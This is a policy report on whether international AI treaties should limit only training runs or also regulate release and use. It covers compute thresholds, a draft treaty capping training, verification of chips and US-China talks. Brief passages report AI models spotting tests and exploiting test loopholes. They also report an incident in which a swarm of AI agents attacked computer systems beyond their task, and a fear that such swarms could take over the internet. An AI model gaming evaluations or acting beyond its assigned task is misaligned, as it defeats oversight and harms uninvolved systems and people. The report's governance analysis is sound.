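# Should International AI Agreements Cover Only Training and Leave Deployment to National Law?

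## How AI models are trained and used, and who governs each stage now

The AI models behind today's chatbots and coding agents each consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the computation that produces or changes the weights. Deployment means putting the trained model to use, whether for the public, for chosen customers or inside the company that built it. Researchers and officials have proposed international agreements on the most capable models. Some proposals, including a draft treaty that would cap the size of training runs, concentrate on training and leave deployment to national governments, while others would bring both under international rules.

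### The stages of a model's life

Pre-training comes first and is usually the largest stage. A developer gathers a very large amount of data, much of it text and code, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token in a passage. The training software compares that prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts each of the model's weights slightly to make the right token more likely. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

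Post-training turns this raw model into something people can use. Developers typically start by training it on examples of good answers. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's judgements, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Both steps change the weights, so they are part of the training run, as pre-training is.

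The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, found that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, the techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although larger pre-training runs still help. The report groups together two different kinds of technique, further training and letting a finished model use more computation to work out its answer. The second leaves the model's weights unchanged and is a form of inference, the general name for running a trained model to produce outputs.

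Before release, and often during training too, the developer and sometimes outside experts test the model for ordinary faults and for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. They also found that reliable testing had become harder, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

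Meanwhile, the developer's own staff may already be using the model to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. This internal deployment often begins well before the public hears of the model, and some models are never deployed any other way.

A developer can release a model to the public in two main ways. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface. It can then monitor for misuse, refuse requests, cut off customers or withdraw the model. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter them. The developer then cannot see how those copies are used and has no practical way to recall them.

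Most people use a model through a product, such as a search engine, a hospital's record system, or a programming tool. The firm that makes the product adds instructions, filters, and connections to data and other software. If the model can take actions through those connections, such as sending email or running programs, engineers call the whole system an agent. The order of the stages and the people involved can vary. A developer may post-train a model again months after its release, and outsiders can do the same if the weights are open.

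### How much computation each stage takes

Engineers measure this computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication or one addition. If N is the number of parameters in a model and D is the number of tokens in its training data, two rules of thumb give the approximate cost:

- Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.
- Inference takes about 2 × N FLOP for each token.

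The 2 comes from the forward pass, in which the chips process a token by multiplying each parameter by some number and adding the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about 6 per parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those N is the number of these active parameters. Both rules leave out some computation, such as the extra work of handling very long inputs, but they are good enough for comparing orders of magnitude.

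Training a model with 100 billion (10¹¹) active parameters on 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a reply of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, excluding the computation needed to read the question. Training therefore takes as much computation as generating about 30 billion such replies.

In terms of hardware, an Nvidia H100, the processor that analysts often use as a yardstick when they count a country's or company's chips, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At this rate the example run would occupy 10,000 H100s for about 17 days. The reply would need the equivalent of half a second on one of them. (Real servers spread a model over several chips and handle many users' requests together, usually less efficiently, so the half-second is only a guide to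 scale.)

The many small jobs a model does in deployment can together use more compute than the one large job of training it. Setting 2 × N × T equal to 6 × N × D gives T = 3 × D, so inference overtakes training once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, whatever its size. In the example, that is 30 trillion tokens. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more in early 2026. If 700 million people all used this one model, and each received ten 1,000-token replies a week, inference would match the compute used in training in a little over four weeks.

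The longer a model's replies are, the fewer it takes to use as much computation as the training run, though the number of tokens needed stays the same. Developers now let models generate many intermediate steps before a final answer. Bengio and colleagues call this technique inference-time scaling and credit it with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. If a hard problem takes 100,000 tokens of such work, solving 300 million problems uses as much computation as the training run.

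### What an international regime could do

Much of the debate concerns the compute threshold, the number of FLOP above which a rule requires the developer to report a training run or get approval for it, or forbids the run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The example run, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall below a threshold set at that figure. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed it.

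A training threshold appeals to regulators because they can apply it before a run starts. The developer chooses N and D in advance, so both sides can calculate whether the run will cross the threshold, whereas the finished model's abilities become clear only through tests and use. Training computation is a rough proxy for those abilities, since two runs of equal size can produce models of quite different skill. It also does not include inference, so the example model could serve a trillion replies, using more than thirty times the computation of its training, and remain below the threshold.

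A threshold determines which runs a rule applies to, but not what the rule requires. An international regime has roughly five options, from mild to severe. It could set common standards that states or companies promise to meet, require reports, verify compliance, require approval for an activity, or ban the activity. Verification could include sending inspectors, tracking chips, or checking what kind of work a data centre is doing, so that each state can tell whether the others are keeping the agreement. In principle, each option is available at every stage.

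| Stage | Standards and reports | Inspection, approval and bans |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Notice of any run above a compute threshold | Inspectors at data centres; a licence for each large run; a cap on size |
| Post-training | Notice of large reinforcement learning runs | A licence for further training of a model already above the threshold |
| Testing | Shared tests for dangerous abilities; exchange of results | A right of access for outside testers |
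| Internal deployment | Reports of serious incidents inside the company | Approval before a model takes part in AI research |
| Release | Notice before release; minimum safeguards | Approval of each release; a ban on open weights above some level of ability |
| Use in products | Reports of accidents and misuse | A ban on named uses, such as certain military ones |

Testing can be part of either training or deployment. A regime might require a model to pass a test before its training run can continue, or before the finished model can be released.

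### Where things stand in December 2026

No international body can approve or stop a training run. At most stages in the table, the developer decides what to do, within the requirements of its home government and its markets. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. They add that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. The EU's AI Act is the best-known example of binding rules, while the accord that leading AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. International bodies have so far mainly produced evidence and principles. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no specific policy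 recommendations.

Talks on AI between the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have advanced further in the past three months than older accounts would suggest, though from a low start. On September 24, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry announced the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI, within their regular trade consultations (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Two days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments confirmed they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

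The White House also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. Its stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote at the time that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's public position is nearly the opposite. Its foreign ministry wants a global AI governance system centred on the United Nations, and in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) a ministry spokesman made that demand while expressing willingness to keep talking to Washington.

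The agenda became slightly more concrete on November 10, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) cites this alongside Trump's remark in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

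Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), gave no results from the new dialogue. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

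Almost everything on this list concerns testing, incidents or use. *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen, who chaired the wider APEC talks, also described a focus on safe deployment and responsible use. The United States and China have not announced any joint limit on training. The United States does constrain Chinese training runs, but it does so unilaterally, by restricting hardware. AsiaOne reported that in mid-November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres whose computing power Chinese firms can rent.

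Should an international agreement on advanced AI limit and check only training and leave deployment to each state (a training-only regime), or should it also set or check rules on inference, release or use (a full-cycle regime)?

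## The case for limiting international control to training

The strongest argument for a training-only regime has five premises:

1. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and these sit in few enough places that outsiders can find them and check what they are doing.
2. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, which could be almost anywhere, and people use the model for purposes that nobody could list in advance.
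3. The right rules for those uses differ between medicine, finance, policing and war, and between states with different political values.
4. Each activity that a treaty covers costs its members some sovereignty, so a wider treaty will attract fewer of them.
5. Stopping a dangerous model from coming into existence is cheaper than containing it afterwards.

The claim that training can be checked depends mostly on hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing those processors. The finished chips are hard to hide in large numbers. An Nvidia H100 draws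 about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines for such a site are visible in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues consider data centres of that size easy to find, and think intelligence services could probably locate ones with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

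Running a model is harder to detect than training one because it needs far fewer chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) to train and can then run on a cluster of only a few. He puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte. Each H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen could just about hold such a model. They would fit in two servers and cost around $400,000 at 2025 prices. Inspectors who can find a data centre with its own substation would have little chance of finding two servers in a basement.

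However, that comparison uses the smallest installation that can run the model. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people also needs large data centres for inference, often the same ones it uses for training. The premise that deployment is diffuse is therefore strongest for open or stolen weights and much weaker for a commercial service, where one company runs the model for all its users.

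Deployment rules must plausibly vary with sectors and political values, though neither Barnett nor Scher and colleagues argue this. A medical regulator wants clinical evidence that a diagnostic tool works, while a banking supervisor worries about unfair lending or about many firms trading on the same signal. A government that censors political speech will not agree with one that protects it on what a chatbot may say about either government. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international agency left that question to individual countries. States would not have to settle such disputes before agreeing to a treaty on training.

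The United States offers a partial parallel. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework written mainly for the federal government, argues that a federal law should displace state law only on the specific safety functions it covers, leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. But this divides authority by subject, which could put some dangerous uses of AI under the central authority, whereas a treaty limited to the training stage would leave all uses to national law. Differences among sectors are therefore a good reason to exclude consumer protection from a treaty, but a weaker reason to exclude deployment altogether.

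A treaty on training would already restrict its members' sovereignty considerably, and extending it to use would restrict it further. Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive than controls on training, and Barnett thinks major powers may find intrusive verification unacceptable, particularly at military sites that house AI chips. Barnett also argues that support for restraint will become harder to win as businesses, armies and ordinary users come to depend on AI, and that a regime that lets people keep the systems they already have would meet less political resistance.

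The recent talks between Washington and Beijing fit this premise poorly, since they have dealt with testing, incidents and military use rather than limits on training. Perhaps that is because statements about use are easy to make when nobody has to verify them.

The case depends most on its last premise, that preventing dangerous models is easier than containing them. Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, could substantially help to develop another model that would, or could be modified to do either. Once such a model exists, governments would have to find and watch even the small clusters able to run it, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Barnett thinks it would be "far less costly to avoid training dangerous models at all".

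### The draft agreement

The most detailed version of these ideas is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Barnett is a co-author, and the whole group works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, so the two papers are best read as one school of thought.

The draft is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which could take decades. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work.

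The core of the draft is a set of limits on training:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban, with the same possible exceptions |

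Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities directly, but they use training computation, measured in FLOP, as a proxy. They set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because they did not expect models at that level to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, and they left a margin for better algorithms. The limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take six times the limit. The EU's threshold is ten times higher, and a developer that crosses it takes on extra duties but can still train the model. As a precedent for a cap below what states already have, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

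The band between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP serves partly as an early-warning system. A developer would have to show the Technical Body its training code and data, and hand over copies of the model on request. The Technical Body could test the model, learn what abilities a given amount of computation now produces, and propose lower thresholds if the results were alarming. It could also pause a run that showed worrying behaviour. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each run in writing before it began, so an American company would need a Chinese official's signature to train a medium-sized model. It is hard to think of a larger concession of sovereignty in commercial technology, and the draft requires it without regulating deployment.

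The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training deals with models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many with open weights. The agreement could not stop people from running these models, but it could prevent large amounts of further training that would make them much more capable.

None of these limits would mean much if states could train on hidden chips. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors know about and can visit. The number follows from the thresholds. Assume, as Scher and colleagues do, that each chip runs at half its theoretical speed in a low-precision 8-bit format, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Sixteen chips then perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and take

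10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week,

to reach the threshold for monitoring. The banned level is a hundred times higher, so a secret run on 16 chips would last two years. Very few individuals own that many H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would leave hobbyists alone.

Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller clusters might have to move to a shared facility, where their owners would use them remotely. The treaty text allows 120 days to locate and gather all clusters above the 16-chip threshold. An appendix on implementation allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, which is probably more realistic.

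Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement should cover existing chips, even though new production will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's stock. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the Executive Council could cap annual production, so that no state could build up a stockpile, withdraw, and then race ahead.

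Inspectors must also know what the declared chips are doing. The draft lists several methods, including tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared jobs to check the declarations. If these methods cannot provide enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off.

A regime that limits only training still has to inspect inference, because inspectors can rule out training on a chip only by learning something about what the chip is doing instead. Suppose a hospital runs a diagnostic model on three servers with eight H100s each. Having 24 chips in one building would exceed the agreement's threshold. The hospital would have to declare the servers and accept monitoring, and it might not be allowed to keep them on its own premises. The agreement would not restrict which diagnoses the model may suggest.

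### Restrictions on research

The training limits would not hold for long if research continued as before, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. The commentary adds research into better inference algorithms. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

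States would have to prevent anyone in their territory from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited work. US and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough that tracking a significant fraction of them may be feasible. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defend it here as the only way to make the other limits last.

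These provisions reach well beyond training. Someone could break the agreement by publishing a paper or designing a chip, without starting a training run. Research restrictions are also much harder to check than limits on data centres, since a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers would leave few traces. The claim that training can be checked and deployment cannot therefore does not quite describe the most developed proposal, which has to regulate research, a diffuse activity, to keep its limits on training effective.

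Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would also forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A reader who puts the risk much lower could still favour a training-only regime, but would probably want a higher cap and might drop the research restrictions. Scher and colleagues also grant that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that its technical basis could deteriorate if governments wait.

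### What the draft leaves to states

The draft would let people keep using the AI services that existed when it took effect, which would preserve the benefits of those services and give states a reason to join. Members could buy chips and run models under supervision, while non-members would be presumed ineligible to buy the chips.

However, no article assigns deployment to national law, and neither does Barnett. Both permit inference without specifying who should regulate it. The effect may be similar in practice, because states can regulate whatever a treaty does not cover. But a clause reserving deployment to states would obstruct later international rules on use, which the Executive Council could otherwise add by amendment.

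The draft also covers deployment directly in a few places. Its first article forbids states to develop or deploy superintelligence. A state that withdraws must cooperate, during a twelve-month notice period, with steps that leave it unable to train or deploy systems above the thresholds. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch one hypothetical route to the full agreement, in which some international rules on use come before any limit on training. The United States and China first renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. At the next stage, they notify each other of major training runs and major deployments. They negotiate the ban on large training runs only at the stage after that.

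Barnett would permit inference on existing models because, he writes, they are not catastrophically dangerous. If a catastrophically dangerous model existed, he would want governments to monitor inference, either by looking for prohibited work, such as developing biological weapons or conducting AI research, or by verifying that chips run only approved models. Scher and colleagues likewise write that for a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, "governance must apply controls to both inference and training".

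If training is easier to check than deployment, and preventing dangerous models is easier than containing them, states have good reasons to start with training. But to safely leave deployment to one another, they also need to believe that no model now in circulation could cause a catastrophe that crosses borders, and that the cap on training will keep it that way. Even in August 2025, Scher and colleagues made this judgement cautiously, saying that existing models did not "obviously seem capable enough" for running them to bring superintelligence substantially closer.

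### Slowing down without a cap

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies called for restraint on somewhat different terms in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories are concerned with how fast companies build new models, which gives some support to focusing on what happens before release. But they also write that the technical and governance tools for deliberate pacing don't yet exist. Satellites can find a data centre, but that doesn't prove to a rival what the chips inside are doing.

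In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His first reason is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

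His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows. He says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so his plan is much less restrictive than a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

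The essay bears on the scope of a treaty only indirectly. Amodei defines pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it. New capabilities come largely from training, so slowing their growth requires slowing or delaying some training, and the evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models. Both points favour early controls. But the definition does not assign training to one authority and deployment to another, so it does not show that Amodei supports a training-only regime.

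Amodei's follow-up two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), if anything supports a broader set of rules. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He also proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He notes that Anthropic has long wanted risk assessments for commercially released models, which is a rule about release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would presumably restrict how a developer uses its own models in research, which is internal deployment.

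Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that can substantially help to build a dangerous successor. Amodei says recursive self-improvement has already started across the industry. He may be overestimating how much the models contribute, or their successors may turn out to be manageable. But if the models do contribute substantially and their successors would be dangerous, some models that companies run today may already meet the definition, and by Barnett's own reasoning governments would have to monitor how those companies use them.

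## The case for international rules on deployment as well

Supporters of wider international rules argue for covering deployment more directly than Barnett does. They think the danger to other countries depends partly on who receives a finished model and with what safeguards, so an agreement should also cover what happens after training. Few of them want an international agency to supervise every chatbot. Their proposals differ mainly in which parts of deployment they would put under international rules, whereas supporters of training-only agreements tend to treat deployment as a single issue.

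### From the training run to the release

In 2023, three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made an early proposal for international rules on deployment in the company's *Governance of superintelligence*. They wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, for AI projects above a threshold of capability or computing resources. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and place restrictions on "degrees of deployment" and levels of security.

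The post doesn't define degrees of deployment, but a natural reading is a scale from use inside the company, to access for vetted customers, to access for the general public, to publication of the weights. An authority could let a model move along that scale as evidence about its safety came in.

Altman and his colleagues would also exempt projects below the threshold from licences and audits of this kind. They would let individual countries decide what an AI may say, so that the authority could concentrate on existential risk. Users would have a lot of control over how their AI behaves, within wide bounds. The three wanted people around the world to set those bounds democratically, but admitted they did not yet know how.

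This would make some deployment decisions international and leave others to national law. Suppose a new model can help a novice make a pathogen. The international authority could restrict it to vetted laboratories in every member state. If the developer later produced a version safe enough for the public, Germany could require it to refuse to deny the Holocaust, while the United States left that choice to the company. If states will never agree on political speech, that is a good reason to leave rules about speech to each of them, but it has little bearing on who should have access to a model that can help make pathogens.

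The division is imperfect, since a safeguard against biological weapons is also a rule about what an AI may say. Someone would have to write a list of forbidden subjects, and some governments would probably try to add to it, for instance by calling advice on evading censorship a threat to public safety. OpenAI's criterion of existential risk would keep the list short if members applied it honestly.

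The post is more than three years old, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a blueprint for a US federal framework. The post is therefore better evidence of how deployment could be divided between international and national law than of what OpenAI would lobby for today.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty looks like the opposite of this approach, but its lead author described a broader ideal a year earlier. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that ideal coordination might restrict both dangerous development and dangerous deployment, perhaps through international approval of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. They thought the field understood AI safety too poorly to discuss such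 a rule in detail, so they worked with limits on pre-training compute instead. They call the size of a pre-training run only "sometimes a proxy for risk" and say that international coordination may later need to focus on post-training or inference.

On this account, a training limit is a second-best rule, and its appeal depends on how well training compute predicts risk. A safety case can also distinguish situations that a compute threshold cannot. A model that is good at finding software flaws may be safe enough when a vetted security team uses it on a company's own servers but quite unsafe as a free download, even though its training compute is the same in both cases.

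Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, shows what a full-cycle regime might look like in practice. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with national rules and adds an international agency on top. Under the national rules, which would tighten over some years, a large model would pass through several checks:

1. The developer tells its government about any planned run above a compute threshold, then around 10²⁶ FLOP. Later it might need a risk assessment or even approval.
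2. It protects the training process and the weights against theft.
3. Large data centres report how customers use their chips, and auditors look for undeclared runs.
4. Independent testers examine the finished model, and a regulator decides whether to authorise its release. The regulator can demand more tests, more safeguards or further post-training.
5. After release, officials keep watching for unexpected uses, abilities and risks.

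In Belfield's scheme, a model trained below the threshold would skip the first step but would still be tested before release. This matters for the scope of a treaty because, if better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with less computation than the threshold, a treaty covering only training would miss it. A release test could still catch it.

Belfield's International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules, monitor whether states and companies follow them, and help spread the benefits of AI. It could begin by checking whether companies had published the safety documents they promised, and whether the developer of a newly released model had notified its government and shared its risk assessment. Remote monitoring and data-centre inspections would come later. A companion agreement on chips, which Belfield models on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would bar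 exports of advanced chips to states without a certified regime. Exclusion would hurt a state in both frontier training and large-scale inference, because companies need those chips for both.

Outsiders can check some kinds of deployment, which partly answers the claim that they can check only training. Commercial releases are public, so a rival government can easily learn that a company has launched a new model and ask to see the test results. But it may never hear about internal deployment or secret military use.

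Belfield also expects the burden to be light. He thinks international governance can focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies, and that only a few of them carry out frontier training runs, each once or twice a year. Even if all ten did, there would be at most 20 runs a year. Developers now update their models between these runs, so a regulator would probably face more release decisions than training runs, but the number would still be tiny compared with the number of users.

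Belfield's argument has two weak points. It assumes that progress will keep coming largely from more computing power, and he says his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if big algorithmic improvements or distributed training changed that. It also relies on national rules that looked firmer in 2024 than they do now. The American reporting requirement rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

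Law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly make the newest argument for covering both stages. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that states can constrain both development and deployment in ways that they can verify, report and independently audit.

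A toy example with invented numbers shows why the scope of verification could matter to a race like this. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, racing while its rival holds back at 2, a race between both at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1, so restraint is the better choice when p is above one half. Now suppose the government is 80% sure that its rival will respect a limit on training, and 60% sure that a rival who does so will also refrain from dangerous uses of the models it already has. The chance of full restraint is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, which is slightly too low for the government to choose restraint. Better checks on training could raise the first number to 100% and the total to 60%, but better checks on deployment could also raise the total by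 raising the second number. Which of these is the easier way to build trust depends on where each side expects the other to cheat.

### Which problems cross borders

Instead of choosing stages, negotiators could ask which problems states solve better together. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, take this approach, and judge nine policy areas by four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

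- **Cross-border externalities.** One country's AI harms people in another, who have no say in its rules.
- **Regulatory arbitrage.** Companies move to places with lax rules, or governments weaken their rules to attract them.
- **Uneven governance capacity.** Some states lack the experts or equipment to do the job alone.
- **Interoperability.** Systems or rules are worth more if they work together across borders.

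The ratings below come from Dennis and colleagues, who grouped the areas under data, compute and models. The last column, added for this report, shows the stage each area mainly concerns.

| Policy area | Benefit of internationalisation | Main stage |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Strong | Training and inference |
| Content provenance | Strong | Use |
| Model evaluations | Strong | Training and release |
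| Incident monitoring | Strong | Mostly use |
| Risk management protocols | Strong | All |
| Data privacy | Lower or mixed | Training and use |
| Data provenance | Lower or mixed | Training |
| Chip distribution | Lower or mixed | Before training and inference |
| Bias mitigation | Lower or mixed | Training and use |

Whether an area concerns training or deployment is a poor predictor of its rating. None of the five areas with strong benefits concerns training alone, and two of them, content provenance and incident monitoring, mostly concern use. Data provenance, which deals with the origin of training data, is the area most clearly about training, and it falls in the weaker group.

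International rules would probably work well for content provenance and incident handling. Content provenance is a record of where an image, video or text came from, including whether AI made it. Someone can fake a video in one country to deceive voters in another, and a label helps only if platforms elsewhere can read it. Similarly, a model that gives dangerous advice in a Spanish hospital may well do the same in a Canadian one, but each health ministry sees only its own cases. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, has proposed cross-border infrastructure for handling such incidents, arguing that they are growing fast while global coordination lags behind.

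*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, a partner in the study, assigns the other four areas to national governments or to looser international cooperation. Chip distribution is a surprising inclusion, because training-only regimes depend heavily on knowing where the chips are.

That doesn't refute the training-only case, however, because the study's nine areas include neither a cap on training runs nor approval of releases, the measures that matter most in this debate. One can still apply the four factors to both. The first three favour an international cap on dangerous training, because the resulting model could harm people anywhere, developers could move their runs to a country outside the agreement, and few states could inspect a large data centre competently. The same three favour international approval of the most capable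 models before release, for much the same reasons. So does interoperability, because a developer would rather pass one set of tests than twenty. By contrast, most of the harm from a poor lending model stays in the country where the bank uses it.

The framework therefore seems to favour international rules on both training and deployment for the most capable models, and national rules for most ordinary applications. It gives less guidance on how strict the international rules should be. States could get much of the benefit in all five strong areas by setting common standards and sharing information, without giving a foreign inspector the power to stop anything. The talks between Washington and Beijing already point in this direction, since the testing and incident alerts that Bessent hoped for in November correspond to two of the five areas.

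### Certifying countries

National regulators could stay in charge of deployment under international rules. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions whose laws and regulators met agreed minimum standards, while national regulators continued to deal with the companies. The closest models are the bodies that set international standards for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering.

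Members would enforce the rules through trade. Each would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. A software company in an uncertified country might then be unable to sell its products in most of the world's large markets.

Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification, after some lead time. Sanctions usually suffer from a collective-action problem, because each state wants the violator punished but would prefer to keep trading with it. If every member's law contained the restrictions, enforcement would be the default, and states would have to act together to avoid it.

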